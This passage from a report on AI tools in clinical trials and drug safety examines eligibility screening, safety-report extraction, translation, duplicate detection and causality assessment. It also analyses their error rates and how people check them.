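A patient whom RECTIFIER wrongly rules out goes through none of these checks. Nobody calls the patient, so neither the patient nor the doctor has any reason to complain. COPILOT-HF also accepted referrals directly from doctors, which gave some of these patients another way to join the trial, but only if their doctor thought of it.

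The randomised trial did not measure how often this happened. Its end points were eligibility decisions, enrolment and differences between groups, and none involved an expert rereading the rejected charts. A rough estimate is possible using recall from the accuracy study. If RECTIFIER again found 92.3 per cent of eligible patients, it missed about 38 in addition to the 458 it found. About one in 13 eligible patients in that arm enrolled, so the trial would have lost perhaps three participants.

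Manual screening probably missed many more eligible patients than RECTIFIER did. If staff left about 900 charts unfinished and 22 per cent of those patients were eligible, staff had yet to identify about 200 eligible people when the comparison ended. A site that cannot read every chart may well miss fewer eligible patients with RECTIFIER. However, marking a chart "ineligible" removes it from the list, while staff can still review an unread chart later.

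Missing eligible people during screening can make a trial's participants less like the patients who will later use the treatment, especially if the software tends to miss a particular kind of person. It does not by itself bias the comparison between treatments, because randomisation comes after screening.

### Differences between patient groups

Mass General Brigham reports no significant differences by race, gender or ethnicity. Blood's slides give the share found eligible in each group.

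| | Manual screening | RECTIFIER and short review |
|---|---|---|
| White | 21.6 per cent | 22.4 per cent |
| Black | 14.3 per cent | 17.1 per cent |
| Asian | 27.3 per cent | 23.5 per cent |
| Hispanic | 9.4 per cent | 18.3 per cent |
| Non-Hispanic | 21.7 per cent | 21.9 per cent |

The results were similar for women and men and showed no consistent trend across levels of neighbourhood deprivation. However, 88 per cent of the patients were white. The trial included only 250 Black patients, 224 Hispanic patients and 39 Asian patients across both arms, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The rate for Hispanic patients was nearly twice as high with RECTIFIER, but even that gap could be due to chance.

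In the AI arm, 22.4 per cent of white patients and 17.1 per cent of Black patients were found eligible. Perhaps a smaller share of Black patients met the criteria, or perhaps RECTIFIER wrongly ruled out more of them. Only a check of rejected charts in each group could distinguish these explanations. Equal rates would not have shown that RECTIFIER was equally accurate for both groups either.

Unlu and colleagues suggest that such errors might arise because people who see doctors less often have fewer notes, and because the notes may reflect the biases of whoever wrote them. The one inclusion question seems particularly vulnerable, because a patient needs recorded evidence of symptoms to pass it. If nobody wrote down that a patient was breathless, GPT-4 would probably answer "no" and the patient would be screened out. Missing evidence on an exclusion criterion would more often let the patient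 through.

AI can also find patients whom the usual methods overlook. Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Unlock EHR Data to Determine Trial Eligibility* reports that AI-assisted screening found 30 patients in seven days, compared with 14 through routine care. A higher proportion of the patients found by AI were Black, and they had less connection to heart failure specialists. The numbers are small and the analysis was exploratory, but these differences are plausible because a search of all the records does not depend on which clinic a patient attends.

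### Other diseases and newer systems

Later studies confirm that people miss many eligible patients. In *Translating evidence into practice*, Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) adapted TrialGPT, a system that uses language models to match patients with trials. In a small subset, the adapted system found nine of the 11 eligible patients, while manual screening found four.

The largest effect in routine care was in cancer. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, a 2026 report on TrialGPT 2.0, describes six months of use by a tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss individual patients' treatment. Trials that the system found and the usual process had missed made up 69 per cent of the clinicians' final recommendations. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose by 90.9 per cent. Because clinicians made the final choice, the result supports using AI to suggest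 additional trials, but would not justify letting it remove trials that clinicians had found.

A newer or larger model does not necessarily miss fewer people. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* tested three models on 85 patients and 341 patient–trial pairs. Mistral-7B, a small model that a hospital could run on its own computers, had a recall of 92.2 per cent, compared with 83.9 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 83.3 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Recall alone does not make it the best of the three, because a model that passed everyone would reach 100 per cent. All three have since been overtaken, but models and human reviewers also disagreed more often on longer criteria, and that finding may stay relevant for longer. Protocol writers could make screening more reliable by splitting a long criterion into several short ones.

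*Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, a meta-analysis, combined studies of how well AI tools identify eligibility criteria in patients' records. Pooled recall was 80 per cent, precision 84 per cent and accuracy 93 per cent. A vendor that quotes only accuracy would leave out recall, the figure that matters most for wrongly excluded patients.

The benefit of pairing people with AI also varies by task. In a randomised evaluation on old cancer records, research staff checked eligibility with or without AI. In *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, a comment on his own study, Parikh concludes that AI improved the staff's work more in some areas than in others, and calls for randomised evidence on "where AI can quietly make things worse". Wrongly excluding an eligible patient is an example of an error that could go unnoticed.

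Two recent designs avoid forcing every patient into "eligible" or "ineligible". *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) describes a system for early cancer trials that adds an "ambiguous" category and emails the investigator when information is missing or uncertain. This helps when the software detects the gap, but it would not send an email if it confidently rejected a patient by mistake. So far Kern has tested the system only on synthetic cases.

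*Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (Leach, Klusty and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that treats eligibility as changeable and suggests steps that could make a patient eligible later. In COPILOT-HF, for example, a patient whose last heart scan was 25 months ago fails a criterion that a new scan would satisfy. A system that permanently rejects patients after one unmet criterion would exclude this patient, even though a doctor could quickly resolve the problem.

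These systems are still some way from routine use at trial sites. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a review from August 2026, calls recruitment and eligibility assessment the most operationally mature use of AI in running trials. The original TrialGPT cut screening time by 42.6 per cent in a user study, but the review notes that nobody has yet shown whether such gains carry over to routine site work. It also notes that developers have tested the leading systems mostly on English-language records.

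### Checking the patients that software rules out

A site can measure wrong exclusions the same way as Octozi's missed discrepancies, by having a clinician read a random sample of rejected charts. The sample has to be fairly large. If 38 of 1,700 rejections were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain only four or five wrong rejections. If the clinician found none in 200, the true rate could still be about 1.5 per cent, or about 25 of the 1,700 patients.

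The share of rejections that are wrong also depends on the proportion of candidates who are eligible. In the accuracy study, where 77 per cent of patients were eligible, more than one in five of RECTIFIER's rejections was wrong. If 22 per cent were eligible, with the same recall and rate of false passes, about one rejection in 44 would be wrong. A site should therefore measure this share on its own list of candidates rather than rely on a figure from a published study.

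Besides the random sample, staff could review the rejections most likely to be mistaken. In a trial like COPILOT-HF, these would include patients with very few notes and patients who failed on a single answer. RECTIFIER links each passage to the original note, so a coordinator checking a failed criterion can start with three passages instead of 120 notes. If those passages do not settle the question, she has to search the rest of the chart, because the evidence may be in a note the program never retrieved.

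## Entering safety reports and removing duplicates

When participant 0417 went into hospital with jaundice, the sponsor received an investigator's form, laboratory results and later a discharge letter. Somebody had to enter the facts in the safety database, translate any documents that were not in English, and make sure that a second report from the hospital was not recorded as a second patient. CIOMS describes an AI system for each of these tasks in an appendix of use cases. People check all output from the extraction and translation systems, but they cannot confirm each result from the duplicate-detection system.

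| | Data extraction (use case A) | Translation (use case C) | Duplicate detection (use case B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A drug company | A drug company and its vendor | A drug regulator |
| Human checking | Every output | Every output | Only the groups of reports that reviewers happen to study |
| Stage | Proof of concept | In use since 2021 | Screens about 8,000 new reports a day |

All three systems are older than the CIOMS guidance, so they show what organisations chose to do without it.

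### Extracting data with GPT-4

The drug company in use case A wanted to know whether GPT-4 could fill in the safety form from source documents. Simpler software that picks out names, countries and event terms had not consistently improved this work. The company's system had three steps:

1. A program converts the documents, with personal details removed, into a uniform format.
2. GPT-4 fills in a template that lists the required fields and gives hints about where in the document to find them.
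3. Another program matches the answers to the permitted values for fields that have a fixed list.

A member of staff then checks the completed fields against a copy of the source document in which the key terms are highlighted.

To measure the benefit, the company randomly assigned four experienced professionals to enter cases either entirely by hand or with GPT-4's answers already in the form. CIOMS reports that using GPT-4 saved an estimated 39 per cent of the time, or about 20 minutes per case. Entering a case by hand must therefore have taken about 51 minutes, and checking and correcting GPT-4's version about 31. On average, GPT-4 extracted 69.4 data points per case and staff corrected 2.4 of them, or about one in 29.

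The time saving is a rough estimate. If the company split the four people evenly, each group had only two, and one slow worker could account for much of the difference. The estimate also covers only data extraction and the initial case report, not the medical assessment that follows. *How Llms Can Advance Safety Case Intake* (Roemming, Hauben and colleagues, 2025) presents the work as a perspective from industry practice, inspired by a proof of concept.

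The company also compared GPT-4's answers with the correct entries across all the source documents and calculated match scores.

| Source of the report | Match scores |
|---|---|
| Clinical studies | 85 to 100 per cent |
| Patient support programmes, which help people use a company's drug | 60 to 100 per cent |
| Published literature | 67 to 100 per cent, from too few documents for statistical analysis |

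Clinical studies scored highest, probably because their paperwork is more uniform, which is encouraging for trial sponsors. But scores as low as 60 per cent are hard to reconcile with so few corrections. The scores may count harmless differences in wording as mismatches, or the cases in the timing test may have been easier than average. Staff may also have missed some errors, since the figure of 2.4 counts only the corrections they made. The company could have checked this by planting known errors in the completed fields and counting how many the staff noticed.

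Even 2.4 corrections per case are a good reason to check every case, especially as the tool still saved time when staff did so. In 1,000 cases, staff would correct about 2,400 data points. If they checked only one case in 20, about 2,280 of those errors would stay in the database. CIOMS does not report which fields needed correction, which matters more than the total number of corrections. A wrong batch number for participant 0417 would be a nuisance, but if GPT-4 left out her hospital admission, the sponsor might classify the case as non-serious and miss the deadline for reporting it to regulators.

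### Translating reports from other languages

In use case C, the vendor handled reports in 16 languages from 32 countries, and translation took about half the effort of processing a foreign-language report. The company and the vendor adapted commercial translation software, starting with Portuguese. A human translator checks each translation and corrects any errors, and the software learns from the corrections at regular intervals. The company then checks a sample of the vendor's finished work, including the translations.

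In the Portuguese pilot, the software reduced translation effort by about 30 per cent. If translation was half of the work, this saved roughly 15 per cent of the total. The partners later added Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Spanish. Fewer than 10 per cent of the outputs now need correction, and the team is considering checking samples instead of every output, with a different sample size for each language.

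The argument for sampling is stronger here than for data extraction, because the team has several years of results from routine use. However, the team measures quality partly with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a translation's wording resembles a good reference translation. The software reached 0.6 within six months, which the team regards as equal to a human translator. But BLEU doesn't weight errors by medical importance, so the score would hardly change if the software turned "the patient did not recover" into "the patient did recover" in a long report.

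Before relaxing the checks, the team would need to know how many of the corrections changed the medical meaning. Relaxing them would also leave fewer of the translators' corrections to train the software on. If the team does switch to checking samples, it could return to full checking for a while after every update.

### Errors that must never occur

*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) shows that an overall translation score can be misleading. The researchers trained a language model to turn Japanese safety reports into English narratives, using reports from the drug company GSK, which funded the work. The model's BLEU score was 0.39, which they describe as relatively high quality. Drug safety experts then examined its translations of 210 cases and found at least one drug-name error in 59 per cent and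 an adverse-event error in 66 per cent. In 12.6 per cent of the cases, the errors would change how a reader interpreted the case. The model was small enough to run on the team's own server, and a current model would probably do better.

Hakim and colleagues call the most serious of these errors "never events", a hospital term for serious incidents that proper safeguards should always prevent. Their main example is a drug name that the model invents or mistranslates. If participant 0417's discharge letter were in Japanese and the English version named a drug she had never taken, a safety physician might blame the wrong medicine for her liver injury. Hakim and colleagues also include misreporting what happened when a patient stopped or restarted a drug, which is important evidence of whether the drug caused the harm, but they have not yet built a check for this error.

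A guardrail, in this context, is a check on what goes into a language model or comes out of it. The team built three.

| Guardrail | What it checks | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | Whether an incoming document resembles earlier safety reports | The system discards the document or sends it to a person |
| Name check | Whether each drug or event name appears in both the original and the translation | A mismatch takes the case out of normal processing, for a person or another program to resolve |
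| Word check | How uncertain the model was about each word | The screen highlights the most uncertain words for a reviewer |

The document check converts each document into an embedding and measures its distance from the most similar reports in the training data. The team tested it on genuine reports and 25 other documents, including Wikipedia articles and fake case reports. Given a randomly chosen genuine report and a randomly chosen other document, the check would rate the other document as more unusual about 80 per cent of the time. That is useful for deciding what a person should look at, but too unreliable for discarding documents automatically. A genuine report in an unusual form, such as a handwritten letter from a patient, might also look unlike the training data, and if the system discarded it automatically, nobody would find out.

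The name check, like PROVE, uses an ordinary program to make the decision. The program looks up drug names in a dictionary that links brand names to generic ones, so a translation may use either. In a random sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug name that the reviewers had marked as invented. This is promising, but 20 cases are far too few to show that errors cannot occur. The check can miss a misspelt name if the correct spelling also appears in the translation. It also would not detect a correctly named drug that was given the wrong role, for example if the translation presented participant 0417's antibiotic as the trial drug.

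The same method works less well for adverse events. Many event names failed to match even in the human translations, perhaps because they contain so many ordinary words. If a sponsor had staff check every such mismatch, they would review many translations that were already sound.

The word check tended to give higher uncertainty scores to the more accurate translations, the opposite of what one would expect. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been overconfident in the cases it got wrong. A sponsor that sent only the most uncertain translations to a person could therefore end up checking the better ones and letting the worse ones through. Before using the scores this way, it would need to confirm on its own reports that higher uncertainty predicts error.

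The team uses guardrails even when a person reads everything afterwards. They want to remove the worst errors before anyone sees them, because a reviewer who corrects an invented drug name may later remember it as true.

### How the FDA finds duplicate reports

Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, define duplicates as multiple reports of the same adverse event in the same patient, after the same product, at a particular time. This can happen when a doctor and a patient both report the event, or when several companies forward the same case. The tool in CIOMS's use case B is the FDA's, according to *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, an entry in the US health department's (HHS) inventory of AI systems. CIOMS itself does not name the regulator. The tool searches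 FAERS, the FDA's database of adverse event reports.

With more than 28 million reports already in the database and about 8,000 arriving each day, comparing every new report with every old one would mean more than 200 billion comparisons a day. The system therefore works in stages:

1. **Filtering.** It discards pairs of reports that do not meet minimum requirements for similarity, based on details such as the patient's age and sex.
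2. **Scoring.** It compares the remaining pairs in detail, using both the form fields and clinical information that software extracts from the narratives. Two scores express how similar the reports are.
3. **Grouping.** It links the pairs that score above a validated threshold into networks and then splits the networks into tightly connected groups.
4. **Choosing a reference report.** It selects the most representative report in each group and marks the others as duplicates, so that statistical searches for new drug risks can leave them out.

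Splitting the networks prevents reports about different patients from being grouped together through a report that resembles both. Suppose report A closely resembles report B, and B resembles C, but A and C clearly concern different people because they describe women of different ages in different hospitals. Linking all similar pairs would still put the three reports in one group.

### From early tests to daily use

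An early version of the matching algorithm gave very different results on two sets of reports.

| Reports | Recall of known duplicate pairs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 77 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Biologics (medicines made from living sources) | 13 per cent | 100 per cent |

The algorithm's combination of low recall and high precision for biologics is fairly safe. The duplicates it misses would have been in the database anyway. A false match is worse because it can remove a real patient from the count.

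The developers then refined the algorithm. CIOMS reports an F-measure (which combines precision and recall) above 0.9 "in some cases". It omits the averages across the reviewers' files in that evaluation, which were 71 per cent for recall and 67 per cent for precision. On average, about a third of the suggested pairs were wrong. These errors did little harm while reviewers treated the output as suggestions, but the output would be a poor basis for removing reports without human review.

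To validate the current system, which adds the grouping stage, medical reviewers labelled the duplicates in a set of 2,300 reports. The system did better on this set than the FDA's existing methods, and the agency approved it for both old and new reports. By 30 July 2025, it had screened more than 30 million reports. CIOMS does not give the recall or precision from this final validation, so readers cannot tell how often the system is wrong.

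CIOMS acknowledges that the FDA does not yet have a solid quality assurance plan for the system, and that nobody has studied how removing duplicates affects the search for safety signals, even though helping that search is one of the main reasons to remove them. The agency plans periodic audits. These details may be out of date, since IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that the FDA began to absorb FAERS into a larger system in March 2026.

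### Whether the difference in checking is justified

People check part of the FDA system's work. When medical reviewers study a series of cases, they can see each group of suspected duplicates and confirm or change the reference report. CIOMS concludes that this eliminates the risk for such reviews. That seems too strong, because a reviewer has less reason to compare two reports that the software has left in separate groups. No one confirms the groups for the statistical searches, which cover the whole database.

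The volume of reports explains much of this. A person can confirm a suggested match by reading two reports, but would have to search millions to confirm that a report has no duplicate. If, for illustration, one new report in ten produced a suggested match and each match took five minutes to check, the FDA would need about 67 hours of work a day to check them all, or eight or nine full-time reviewers. That is expensive but possible, so volume is only part of the explanation.

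The harm from an error depends on whether the software misses a duplicate or wrongly matches two separate cases. A missed duplicate can make a drug look more dangerous than it is, but the false alarm will probably lead someone to read the reports and notice the repetition. Missed duplicates can still do harm, because CIOMS points out that they can also make the link between a drug and an event look weaker. A false match can make a risk look smaller, which leaves nobody with a reason to check the reports. In a database of 30 million reports, most single false matches probably have no visible effect. But if a new drug has only five reports of liver failure and the software wrongly merges two of them, that could delay an investigation.

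HHS lists the system as neither safety-impacting nor rights-impacting. This seems to conflict with the work of the FDA's own staff, as Janiczak and colleagues write that duplicates make safety signals harder to identify and evaluate. Removing duplicates should therefore improve safety, though removing the wrong reports could harm it.

Errors in duplicate detection are easy to reverse in principle, because the system marks the extra reports and a reviewer can restore one. A company can also correct an extraction error by sending the regulator a follow-up report. Somebody has to discover either error first. A safety physician who reads participant 0417's whole case may well notice a wrong date, but she would not notice that the participant was missing from a statistical count.

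These considerations justify the FDA's decision not to have people confirm every result, but people should still check samples regularly, which would take very little time by comparison. Reviewers could read 200 suggested matches a month in about 17 hours, at five minutes per match. The sample should include extra matches involving rare, serious events and new drugs, where one lost report matters most. CIOMS suggests using the groups that reviewers confirm during their case studies, but those studies concentrate on drugs already under suspicion and may not represent the rest of the database.

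Without collecting new data, the FDA could also study how removing suspected duplicates affects safety signals. It would run the same statistical search with and without them, and have reviewers read the reports behind every signal that appeared or disappeared. Signals that disappeared would deserve the most attention, because some might be real.

The contrast with data extraction arises partly because the two tools are at different stages of use. The company in use case A checked everything in a small experiment, and CIOMS does not describe how the company would oversee the tool in routine use. The FDA's system already runs on the whole database. A company that received hundreds of thousands of cases a year might also want to check fewer of them, and would then need a quality plan like the one the FDA has yet to complete.

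A trial sponsor has less excuse for leaving the removal of duplicates to software. Each participant has a number, so a fixed rule can find most repeated reports by comparing participant numbers, event terms and dates. Matching reports by resemblance is also riskier in a trial, because people at the same site take the same drug, have similar illnesses and often have the same coordinator writing their reports. The few hundred serious events in a typical large trial would produce only a handful of suspected duplicates, so a safety physician could read both reports in each pair before anyone removed one.

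## Judging whether a drug caused an event

Once the safety database holds one accurate record of a case, somebody has to judge whether the event was serious, whether the drug may have caused it, and whether the sponsor already knew the drug could cause such an event. In a trial, the answers determine whether the sponsor must report the case to regulators within days. Software can gather many of the facts, but experts who read the same facts often disagree about causality, so it is hard to define a correct answer for the software.

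### Who decides, and by when

US rules divide the work between the investigator and the sponsor. Under 21 CFR 312.64, as published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the investigator must report a serious adverse event to the sponsor immediately, whether or not she blames the drug. In the same report, she has to say whether she sees a "reasonable possibility" that the drug was the cause. (Events that the trial counts as outcomes, such as deaths in a survival study, normally follow the protocol instead.)

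The sponsor's duties are in 21 CFR 312.32 (eCFR, *IND safety reporting*). An investigational new drug application (IND) is the filing that lets a sponsor test an unapproved drug in people in the United States.

| Question | Who answers it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Was the event serious? | Investigator and sponsor, and a "yes" from either is enough | Death, immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity, a birth defect, or an important medical event that may need treatment to prevent one of these |
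| Was it unexpected? | Sponsor | The investigator brochure, the sponsor's summary of what it knows about the drug, does not list the event or lists it as milder or less specific |
| May the drug have caused it? | Both, but the sponsor's answer determines whether it reports | There is evidence to suggest a causal relationship |

If all three answers are "yes", the sponsor must notify the FDA and every participating investigator within 15 calendar days of determining that the case qualifies. For a fatal or life-threatening reaction, it must notify the FDA within seven calendar days of first receiving the information. A slow causality assessment therefore leaves less time to meet the seven-day deadline, but it delays the start of the 15-day period. The sponsor must still review safety information promptly, so it cannot postpone the assessment to gain time.

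The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation also sets limits of seven and 15 days, but it counts both from when the sponsor became aware of the reaction. Investigators there normally have 24 hours to report a serious event to the sponsor. ICH E6(R3) likewise expects an immediate report that includes the investigator's causality assessment, and refers sponsors to an older ICH guideline, E2A, for expedited reporting.

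In December 2025, the FDA replaced its 2012 guidance for sponsors and investigators on the US rules with separate final guidances for each group, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The regulation itself did not change.

### When the investigator and the sponsor disagree

Suppose an event is serious and unexpected, and the two parties have each assessed causality.

| Investigator suspects the drug | Sponsor suspects the drug | Expedited report under US rules | Expedited report under ICH E2A |
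|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No | No |

PROMETRIKA, a consultancy that runs safety services for sponsors, says the American position is based on the sponsor having better information, since the sponsor usually keeps the drug's global safety database. The investigator has examined the patient but may never have seen another case.

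European practice follows the ICH rule. The European Commission's 2011 guidance, written for the law that preceded the current Regulation, told sponsors not to downgrade an investigator's causality assessment and to include both opinions if the sponsor disagreed with the investigator. If participant 0417's investigator blamed the trial drug and the sponsor's physician blamed the antibiotic, the sponsor would send an expedited report to the European authorities but not to the FDA. The case would still count in the sponsor's later analyses across participants. If the sponsor changed its assessment after further investigation, it would have 15 days to report the case to the FDA.

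The European rule misses fewer suspected reactions but produces more reports. Before the US rule changed in 2010, many sponsors reported every serious event for which they could not rule out the drug as the cause. FDA officials found most expedited reports uninformative, according to RAPS. The FDA's office for blood diseases and cancer alone received an average of 17,686 a year between 2006 and 2014, or about 48 a day. A reviewer with that many reports to read could easily miss an important one, so a tool that labels every doubtful event as drug-related is not necessarily the safe choice.

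### Whether a person has to make the judgement

The investigator is an individual under both US and EU law, so her causality assessment has to come from a person. She may consult software first, and the rules do not specify how much thought she must give its suggestion before signing off on it.

The sponsor can be a company, and its duty is much less personal. US law refers to the sponsor's "view" of whether an event is serious. It calls for "appropriate medical judgment" only about important medical events that do not involve death, a hospital stay or one of the other listed outcomes. *Investigator Responsibilities* (2021), an FDA draft of the new investigator guidance, states that the sponsor must evaluate the evidence and "make a judgment" about how likely the drug is to have caused the event. That wording suggests that a person makes the judgment, but it does not require a physician to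 assess each case.

FDA's final guidance, *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025), lets a sponsor choose which individual, group or entity reviews safety data and makes reporting decisions, according to a blog post about it, *FDA guidance "Sponsor Responsibilities"* (2025). The examples are committees of experts, so "entity" probably does not cover a computer program. A sponsor that used a program in this role would remain accountable for every case the program got wrong.

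The rule for disagreements between sponsor and investigator affects how much harm such a program could do. In the United States, a sponsor that relied on software alone would let the software's output override the judgment of the physician who had examined the patient. Under the ICH rule, the output could not override the investigator's suspicion of the drug. But if the investigator and the software both wrongly ruled out the drug as the cause, the sponsor would have no physician reviewing the case to catch the error.

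### Liver injury in a participant who takes paracetamol

Participant 0562, also fictional, is 47 and takes her first dose in the cholesterol trial on 1 September. On 22 September she goes into hospital with jaundice. Her alanine aminotransferase is 640 units per litre, 16 times the upper limit of normal. She has been taking paracetamol for back pain, but the form says only "as needed". The investigator stops both the trial drug and the paracetamol that day, and by 6 October the enzyme has fallen to 95.

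The FDA's factors for judging causality, quoted by RAPS, include timing, biological plausibility, laboratory and animal evidence, and what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the drug. A program can calculate that 21 days passed between a patient's first dose and hospital admission. Many drugs that injure the liver do so within the first few months, so that interval would be consistent with a drug-induced liver injury. But if only a few hundred people have ever taken the drug, nobody knows how soon it usually causes injury.

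A paracetamol overdose damages the liver within days, so to assess paracetamol as the cause, the physician needs to know how many tablets the participant took in the week before 22 September. The date of the first trial dose is irrelevant to that assessment. After a large overdose, the enzyme often rises into the thousands and then falls rapidly. A value of 640 makes a large overdose less likely, though the level could have peaked before anyone took blood. Viral hepatitis, gallstones and alcohol are other possible causes.

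The participant stopped taking both the trial drug and paracetamol on 22 September, so her recovery could have resulted from stopping either one. Restarting the trial drug alone might settle the question, but it could cause liver failure, so no responsible physician would do it just to find out.

| Evidence | What software can assemble | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Dates of doses, symptoms and blood tests on one timeline | Whether the interval fits this drug and this type of injury |
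| Other causes | Medicines, illnesses and test results from the whole file | Whether any of them explains this injury better |
| Effect of stopping | Enzyme values before and after the last dose | What the fall means when two drugs stopped together |
| Biological plausibility | Animal findings and reports on similar drugs | Whether they are relevant at the participant's dose |
| Missing facts | A list of absent tests and a draft query about the tablets | Which answer could change the conclusion, and whether to report before it arrives |

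The query should cover every product the participant took, because many cold remedies contain paracetamol and she may not have counted them. If she says she took two tablets on most days, the trial drug is the more likely cause. If she took 20 a day for a week, paracetamol is more likely, although the trial drug might have made her liver more vulnerable. No calculation can determine the cause from these answers.

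The sponsor probably should not wait for her reply. The US regulation gives liver injury as an example of an event so strongly associated with drugs that a single occurrence can justify a report. If the brochure lists only raised liver enzymes, this event is also unexpected because it is more severe, and the regulation gives nearly the same example, with hepatic necrosis. The event would also be unexpected if the brochure mentioned liver injury only for similar drugs.

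PROMETRIKA adds that in a blinded trial, the sponsor should find out which treatment the participant received before sending such a report. If the participant was on placebo, no report is necessary. The treatment code can quickly rule out the drug as the cause when clinical reasoning could not, but the sponsor has to keep the code from the staff who run the trial.

### The Naranjo score and the WHO-UMC categories

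Physicians usually assess causality by weighing all the evidence in their heads, which pharmacovigilance calls global introspection. Structured methods break the judgement into smaller questions. The best known is the ten-question scale that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. A total score of nine or more makes a reaction "definite", five to eight "probable", one to four "possible", and zero or less "doubtful".

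The result for participant 0562 depends on four of the ten questions. The other six score zero because they concern things that did not happen or are unknown, such as the effect of restarting the drug.

| Question | Paracetamol could explain the injury | Not yet known | No other cause found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve after the drug was stopped? | +1 | +1 | +1 |
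| Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Could another cause alone explain it? | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | 3 (possible) | 4 (possible) | 6 (probable) |

A program can add up the points without error, and could answer the first and third questions from the form. But the category depends on the paracetamol question, which the physician still has to answer. The scale also gives a point for the recovery, even though the participant stopped two drugs. Hepatologists have a more detailed scale for liver injury, RUCAM, but it also requires someone to judge how suspect the other medicines are.

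The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages WHO's database of suspected drug reactions, classify events using descriptions instead of points. Their system, WHO-UMC, has the categories "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", and two more for cases that lack information. An event is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but a disease or another drug could also explain it, and "probable" if those explanations are unlikely. Participant 0562's injury is "possible" for now. An assessor could also call it "conditional" if the missing facts were essential and on their way.

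With either method, the sponsor must still make a yes-or-no decision about whether to send a report. A reaction rated "possible" may or may not have enough evidence behind it to suggest causation under US law. A sponsor that programmed its software to report every reaction rated "possible" or higher would be setting a policy on that question, and its physicians should know about it.

### What disagreement between experts does to a test

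Naranjo and colleagues developed their scale because assessors often disagreed. They had two physicians and four pharmacists independently classify 63 suspected reactions as definite, probable, possible or doubtful, using the ordinary definitions of those terms. Pairs of assessors agreed on 38 to 63 per cent of cases. Kappa, a measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was between 0.21 and 0.40. When the same people later reassessed the cases with the scale, agreement rose to between 83 and 92 per cent.

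The scale's designers ran this study, and it was small, but it is still good evidence that structure makes assessors more consistent. Assessors who agree can still all be wrong, as everyone who used the scale on participant 0562 would give the trial drug the same questionable point for her recovery.

Disagreement between experts also limits how well anyone can test a model, because the usual test compares the model's answers with theirs. Suppose each expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts would then agree in 82 per cent of cases. A model that was always right would score only 90 per cent against one expert's answers. A model that scored 95 per cent would look better, but it would have to share at least half of that expert's mistakes.

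Nobody knows how often experts are right, so the ceiling for a given set of cases is unknown. A sponsor can at least have two physicians assess the same cases separately and see whether the model disagrees with them more than they disagree with each other. Placebo-controlled trials allow another check, because a drug cannot have caused an event in a participant who never took it. If a model that cannot see the treatment code attributes a placebo case to the drug, that is a known error. The same test would work on the physicians. It measures only false alarms, though, because an event in a patient on the active drug may have had another cause.

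### A causality model trained on 50,000 cases

CIOMS describes one causality model in detail in its appendix, as use case E. A drug company built the model to predict whether its medical experts would judge that a drug had caused an event. The cases were solicited reports about marketed drugs, meaning those a company receives through organised contact with patients, for example in a patient support programme.

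The team first worked with drug safety physicians on a decision tree called CASCADE. An assessor using it answers a fixed series of questions, such as whether the product label lists the event and whether the timing is plausible, and gets a written reason for the result. The team then based a Bayesian network on the tree. This type of model represents each piece of evidence as a point in a diagram and uses probabilities to calculate how the evidence affects the conclusion.

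The network used these kinds of information:

- whether the label lists the event, and what the person who reported it thought had caused it
- whether the timing fits, and what happened if the patient took the drug again
- the patient's medical history and other drugs
- the class of drug, the type of event, and whether the pair appears unusually often in safety databases

The team trained the network on 50,000 cases that experts had assessed and tested it on another 20,000. It found 90.0 per cent of the drug–event pairs that the experts had judged related, and 77.8 per cent of the pairs it classified as related matched the experts' judgement. For every 1,000 related pairs, it would miss 100 and add about 257 that the experts had judged unrelated. A second network, which learned the connections between pieces of evidence from the data alone, did worse, so the physicians' knowledge evidently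 helped.

These results are respectable for predicting what one company's experts would say. The team took the cases from a period when the company assessed causality consistently, which makes the answers easier to learn but also makes the model specific to how that company judges cases. There is no public set of cases with agreed answers for independent testing, and CIOMS suggests creating one.

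The model also relied a good deal on the reporter's opinion. If the company's experts usually agree with the reporter, a rule that copied the reporter's opinion might score well too. CIOMS does not compare the model with such a rule, so it is hard to tell how much the other evidence contributed.

For an investigational drug, the model would lack some of its most useful evidence, because the drug has no product label and few if any reports in the databases of marketed drugs. The events that matter most for expedited reporting are, by definition, those that the brochure does not list. If the model has learned that unlisted events are usually unrelated to the drug, it would tend to classify the cases that the sponsor has to report as unrelated. The sponsor would need to retrain it on trial cases, and would have far fewer than 50,000 of them.

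The team wanted better evidence about other explanations. According to CIOMS, data on patients' diseases and on why they took other drugs might show whether an event was really a symptom of an illness. More complete data, such as hospital records, could improve the model's estimates of how soon a reaction normally begins. The case of participant 0562 depends entirely on these two questions.

CIOMS treats this use of CASCADE as lower-risk because it covers only solicited reports about marketed drugs. Physicians helped build the model and review the data, and CASCADE's description as a support tool implies that a safety expert makes the final decision. But the project did not specify how people would oversee the model in live use, and CIOMS says the network's reasoning is still hard to interpret.

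### "Trust but verify" and language models

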